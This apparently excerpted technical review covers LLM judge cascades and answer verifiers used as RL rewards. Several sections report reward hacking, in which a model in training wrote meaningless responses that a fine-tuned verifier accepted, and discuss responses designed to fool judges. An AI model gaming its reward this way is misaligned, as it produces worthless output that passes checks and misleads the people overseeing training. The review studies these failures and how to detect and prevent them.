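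Reinforcement learning made the written reasoning much more useful. After the model was fine-tuned on verdicts alone, reasoning on every item raised its average accuracy by only 0.4 points. Zhu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, starting the model from both the right and the wrong first verdict so that it learned to correct itself. After that, reasoning added 6.1 points. This supports the idea that CompassVerifier gained little from reasoning because it had too little training in it, although CAMEL's task is different.

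*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a two-model cascade. JEV is a commercial service that returns label probabilities and no text. The cascade passes JEV's uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive reasoning model. Li and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.9 using 96 pairs of responses, then tested it on 1,610 new pairs.

| Test pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Share escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
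|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31% | 41% |

The cascade could beat GPT-6 because the two judges make different mistakes and JEV escalated 85% of the pairs it got wrong. The saving was much smaller on JudgeBench, which has harder questions about knowledge, mathematics and code.

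JEV's confidence was less useful when the worse response was the more elaborately written one, because JEV was then more often confidently wrong. On general responses with no reference text, JEV was right only 53.5% of the time but had an average confidence of 0.91, a mismatch that no confidence threshold can fix.

The same method saved less with open models as the first stage. With Qwen3.5-27B, the system could keep only 55% of the first verdicts on RewardBench and 20% on JudgeBench. However, the open language models had to state their confidence as a number, so this result doesn't show how well their token probabilities would have worked.

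Cascades improve little on the best single judge when both judges make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a cascade matched the best language-model judge at less than half its cost on seven test panels, but improvements over the best single judge were mostly small.

None of these cascades was a small answer verifier tested at scale against reference answers. JEV's only test against reference answers used 150 multiple-choice items, and it agreed with 94.0% of the labels, compared with 96.7% for GPT-6. Developers would need to test an escalation threshold on their own data.

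Li and colleagues recommend doing this with about 100 labelled items. For each threshold, the developer scores every item as 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is acceptable if

mean − 1.645 × standard deviation / √n ≥ −0.02

where n is the number of items. The developer then picks the acceptable threshold that escalates the fewest items. The second term allows for the small sample. Without it, the chance of choosing a threshold that loses more than two points was about 45%, and with it about 5%.

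Answer type is a simpler signal than confidence for deciding which items to escalate. Escalating only the VerifierBench items whose answers are numbers or formulas, 28% of the total, would catch more than half of CompassVerifier-32B's errors without using any probabilities. A confidence threshold is worth using only if it catches more errors than this with the same number of tokens.

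## What happens when the verdict is used as a training reward

An escalation threshold chosen on 100 labelled items works only while new responses resemble those items. In reinforcement learning, responses gradually drift away from them because each round of verdicts changes the model that writes the next responses. A verifier that wrongly accepts one response in a thousand loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on a fixed benchmark. In training, rewarding that kind of response can make it more common, until the same fault affects most verdicts.

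Responses also change during training because the model improves. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify, an answer matcher, rejects more correct answers as the model writing them gets stronger. On average, it accepted 92% of correct answers from two long-reasoning models and a higher share from weaker models. A matcher that is adequate at the start of training may therefore limit the model's improvement later.

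### Rules alone and rules with a second stage

Huang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of math problems. One run took its rewards from Math-Verify alone. The others used the hybrid, in which a small language model rechecks the answers that Math-Verify rejects. They tested the trained models on six math benchmarks, from school arithmetic to the AIME 2024 competition, and reported scores for the best saved checkpoint of each run.

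They repeated part of the experiment on Skywork-OR1, a harder math set, and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers fields such as physics and finance. They scored the models for WebInstruct-Verified on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All scores are percentages.

| Source of reward | DeepScaleR, six math benchmarks | Skywork-OR1, six math benchmarks | WebInstruct-Verified, GPQA-Diamond |
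|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With untrained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| With general-verifier (1.5B) | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With R1-Distill-Verifier (1.5B) | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding the untrained DeepSeek model raised the average from 55.0 to 57.3. More than a third of that gain comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The evidence for a gain is stronger, because general-verifier also beat the rules on all three training sets. Its largest lead, 3.6 points, was on WebInstruct-Verified, where Math-Verify accepts only 47% of correct answers.

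Rechecking rejected answers in a second stage added 25.7% to the training time. A run took about three days on 32 H100 processors, or about 2,300 processor-hours, of which rechecking used roughly 500 to 600. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the 2.3-point gain cost about $1,000. Longer training with rules alone would not have produced the same gain, because the gap persisted as training went on. *TinyV*, whose small verifier also rechecks only rejected answers, gained 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6% more time per step, according to Gupta and Joshi.

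### A more accurate verifier that failed

Huang and colleagues expected a fine-tuned second stage to do even better. They made R1-Distill-Verifier by training the same DeepSeek model on about 20,000 of its own written verdicts, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o. On responses that Math-Verify had rejected, this training raised precision from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62%.

The fine-tuned verifier worked less well as a reward than the untrained one. On DeepScaleR, the run using it peaked at 55.6, barely above the run with the rule-based reward, and later collapsed. On Skywork-OR1, its best result was 3.2 points below that of the rule-based reward. On the science questions, the model trained with it scored slightly lower than before training.

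The cause was reward hacking, in which a model in training earns higher rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of improving at the task. The model had learned to write meaningless responses that the verifier accepted.

The rising rewards gave no clear sign of a problem. Huang and colleagues checked them by having the model answer 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and asking GPT-4o to judge the answers. The average reward stays close to GPT-4o's average when the verifier is sound. With R1-Distill-Verifier, the two separated after about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, 400 on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. On DeepScaleR, the reward surged while GPT-4o's average fell steeply towards the end.

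A proof by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, shows why an outside check of this kind is necessary. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, then:

share of correct responses = p × (1 − q)

Suppose the share of responses the verifier accepts, p, rises from 0.60 to 0.70, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong, q, rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The average reward rises by 10 points, but the share of responses that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 49%. The training record contains p but not q, so no method that uses only the record can distinguish a run in which every accepted response is right from one in which some are wrong.

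Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses and using the results to correct training. In their experiment with a language model, this reversed a decline in correctness. But the auditor has to be reliable. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which GPT-4o accepted an average of 14.6% of responses designed to fool a judge, so Huang and colleagues' check could have missed some hacking.

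### Output format or training data

Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers directly by pairing 471 questions with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative response, all of which a verifier should reject. The table gives a simple average of the acceptance rates for the six kinds they present as representative.

| Verifier | Output | Wrongly accepted | Hacking when used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
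| xVerify-0.5B | Label | 0.1% | Not tested |
| xVerify-3B | Label | 0.4% | None found |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Reasoning | 0.5% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 4.9% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reasoning | 6.9% | Not tested |
| General-verifier (1.5B) | Reasoning | 14.2% | None found |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Long reasoning | 18.4% | None found |
| R1-Distill-Verifier (1.5B) | Reasoning | 22.4% | Yes |
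| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Reasoning | 32.9% | Not tested |

The two labelling verifiers made almost no errors of this kind. In a DeepScaleR run with xVerify-3B as the second stage, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's average throughout. In another run, the model being trained also did not exploit the untrained DeepSeek verifier, even though that verifier accepted 18% of the test responses. Huang and colleagues suspect that the 7-billion-parameter model in training was too weak to find the fault. If so, a stronger model might find it.

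They offer two reasons why labels are safer. A misleading response can steer the text that a reasoning verifier writes. Training on a choice between two labels may also teach a verifier to ignore features of the response unrelated to the answer. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments don't test either separately.

Acceptance rates among the reasoning verifiers range from 0.5% to 33%, so output format can't be the whole explanation. The underlying model also matters a great deal. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted almost five times as many of these responses as the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B. General-verifier is built on a model from the math family, R1-Distill-Verifier on a long-reasoning model, and xVerify-0.5B on an ordinary Qwen2.5 model.

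Training data probably matters too. R1-Distill-Verifier was trained on a strong 32-billion-parameter model's responses to 1,000 questions, and probably few of those responses were meaningless. xVerify's training examples came from 19 models of very uneven quality.

Results from *AdvJudge-Zero*, one of the papers in Gupta and Joshi's survey, also suggest that the judge's training data matters. Its judge gives a binary verdict, apparently without reasoning first, yet 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed because the model had found responses that the judge wrongly accepted. Fine-tuning the judge on known examples of such responses cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse of this kind on two datasets. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

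To separate the two causes, a team would have to train four versions of one model on the same items, using each format with and without meaningless responses, and then use each version as a reward. Until someone does this, a labelling verifier is the safer choice on current evidence, but a developer should still test it.

### CompassVerifier as a reward

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a variant of GRPO on Open-S1, a set of hard math problems. They compared CompassVerifier with Math-Verify and with several other models, using each as the only source of reward. The scores are percentages averaged over 32 attempts per question.

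| Source of reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Math-Verify | 63.1 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6 | 19.6 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.2 | 19.8 | 16.6 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 82.2 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 83.3 | 21.2 | 17.2 |

As a training reward, CompassVerifier-7B beat Math-Verify by 12.3 points on AIME 2024 and 10.1 on AIME 2025, several times the gains in Huang and colleagues' runs. The choice of training problems probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues removed every problem with a whole-number answer, leaving the fractions, roots and formulas that rule-based verifiers handle worst. These problems are a demanding test of verifiers, but gains this large are unlikely on an ordinary math set.

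The differences among the language models are much smaller. On VerifierBench, CompassVerifier-7B's labels were 23.7 points more accurate than those of the untrained Qwen2.5-32B, but a model trained with CompassVerifier-7B as the reward scored only 1.6 points higher on AIME 2024 and 1.9 points higher on AIME 2025 than one trained with Qwen2.5-32B. VerifierBench leaves out easy items, which inflates the accuracy gap. CompassVerifier-32B was more accurate than the 7B version on the benchmark but no better as a reward on either AIME set.

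### CoSineVerifier as a reward

Feng and colleagues started from a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and trained it with GRPO on 42,000 competition problems from three public sets. They report that CoSineVerifier improved results by 1.7 to 6.6 points on AIME 2024 and by 1.8 to 6.0 points on AIME 2025. Each range covers several comparisons, and its upper end is presumably the lead over the weakest baseline, which could be Math-Verify or the model before training. The gain over Math-Verify's rules is therefore at most the upper end of each range. The ranges also don't separate the labelling versions from the version that uses tools.

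Verdicts use few tokens compared with the responses they judge. Three passes through 42,000 problems with eight responses each require about a million verdicts. If responses average 5,000 tokens (an assumption; the limit was 16,384), the model in training writes about 5 billion tokens. Verdicts of 95 tokens, the tool version's average, add about 2% to that. An untrained Qwen3-4B, at 1,157 tokens per verdict, would add 23%.

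### Labels and reasoning in the same setup

Only Huang and colleagues' DeepScaleR runs allow a direct comparison of the two formats as rewards. They give these scores on AIME 2024:

| Second stage after Math-Verify | Output | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15.3% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier (1.5B) | Reasoning | 17.8% |
| General-verifier (1.5B) | Reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | Long reasoning | 20.4% |
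| xVerify-3B | Label | 21.7% |

The labelling verifier has the highest score, but it leads the untrained DeepSeek model by less than half a question out of 30 and has twice as many parameters. Labels seem to have done at least as well as written reasoning here, using far fewer tokens. General-verifier accepts more of the difficult correct answers than xVerify-3B, but that advantage didn't carry over to AIME.

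xVerify hasn't always helped this much. In Chen and colleagues' own training test, it beat Math-Verify by only 0.8 points, Gupta and Joshi report.

### How much random error training tolerates

If a verifier's errors are random, one number predicts their effect fairly well. It is Youden's index, J:

J = share of correct responses accepted − share of incorrect responses accepted

J is also the difference between the average reward of a correct response and that of an incorrect one. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a program that gives every response the same verdict has a J of 0. The invented verifier in the earlier table of 1,000 verdicts accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of incorrect ones, so its J is 0.85.

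*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as natural selection among ways of answering. When J is positive, the wrong ways die out, and noise mostly slows this down. When J is zero, training makes no progress, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero. The type of error also matters somewhat. With J at 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

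Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how well training tolerates wrong rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems, where running the code gives a trustworthy reward, and reversed the results for a random share of the groups of responses. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one point of the run with no reversals, and within about two points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these losses, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

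Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. It turns every advantage in the group from positive to negative or the reverse, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is:

average advantage = (1 − 2p) × true advantage

At 20% noise, the model still gets 60% of the correct signal, and that signal points in the right direction. Reversing the results of individual responses did more harm than reversing those of whole groups. With 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 for individual reversals and 0.891 for group reversals, compared with 0.900 without noise.

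Choosing the verifier with the higher J would have been a mistake in Huang and colleagues' runs. On the responses that Math-Verify rejected, the published figures imply a J of roughly 0.57 for R1-Distill-Verifier, which collapsed, and 0.44 for its untrained version, which did not. By J alone, even a mediocre answer verifier should be good enough. xVerify-8B's error rates on VerifyBench-Hard, which consists of disputed items, imply a J of about 0.59.

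### Errors that follow a pattern

Real verifiers don't err at random. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the code runner with a language model that predicted the test results, training reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two verifiers differ in more than accuracy, but the loss with the smaller model is far larger than any loss from 20% random noise.

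In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added chosen faults to an exact verifier for decimal sums, then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3.

Consistent false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. A model can work around consistent false negatives only if it can answer in another way that the verifier accepts, so it learns nothing in a subject where the verifier rejects every answer.

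Consistent false positives did lasting damage. One faulty verifier accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every response, so the advantages within each group were zero and learning stopped early. The team then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended with worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards steadily pushed answers too high or too low. Answer verifiers commonly tolerate rounding, so similar faults could occur in practice.

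In other runs, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. Accuracy ended at 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% with an exact verifier. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses with the word would get from a perfect verifier. If the word tends to appear in good solutions, the model keeps solving problems but stops improving. Training reinforces a bad method if the word tends to accompany it.

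Accuracy measured before training is therefore only a rough guide. In a test by Yan and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the model worse than before training, and judges with 92% or more improved it.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) divides recent work into two groups. One finds that training withstands verifier errors and that any reward hacking comes from habits the base model already had, while the other finds that training amplifies hacking. Gupta and Joshi argue that sorting the errors by type resolves most of the conflict, since the reassuring results come mainly from experiments with random noise. Huang and colleagues' runs are consistent with this explanation.

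Wrong reference answers are a separate problem that a verifier can't solve by comparing answers more carefully. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes them as harder to fix than verifier errors, because engineers can often fix a verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the paper's training data included a model's own wrong answers as references, average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the references wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

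### Checks before and during training

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching for false positives with automatically generated test responses before training, and comparing strict and lenient versions of the verifier. Applied to Huang and colleagues' verifiers, such a test would have flagged R1-Distill-Verifier, but also two reasoning verifiers that caused no visible trouble.

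A developer can use a better verifier on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues used the exact verifier on every tenth step and the faulty one on the rest. This rescued most of the runs that had stopped improving early. Runs that had collapsed needed the exact verifier on every second step, and even then the model usually kept the habit that the faulty verifier rewarded, alongside correct work.

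The same schedule could combine the two output formats. If a labelling verifier judged nine steps out of ten and a reasoning verifier with 1,000-token verdicts judged the tenth, the average would be about 101 output tokens per verdict. However, Egashira and colleagues' second verifier was never wrong, and a reasoning verifier would make errors of its own.
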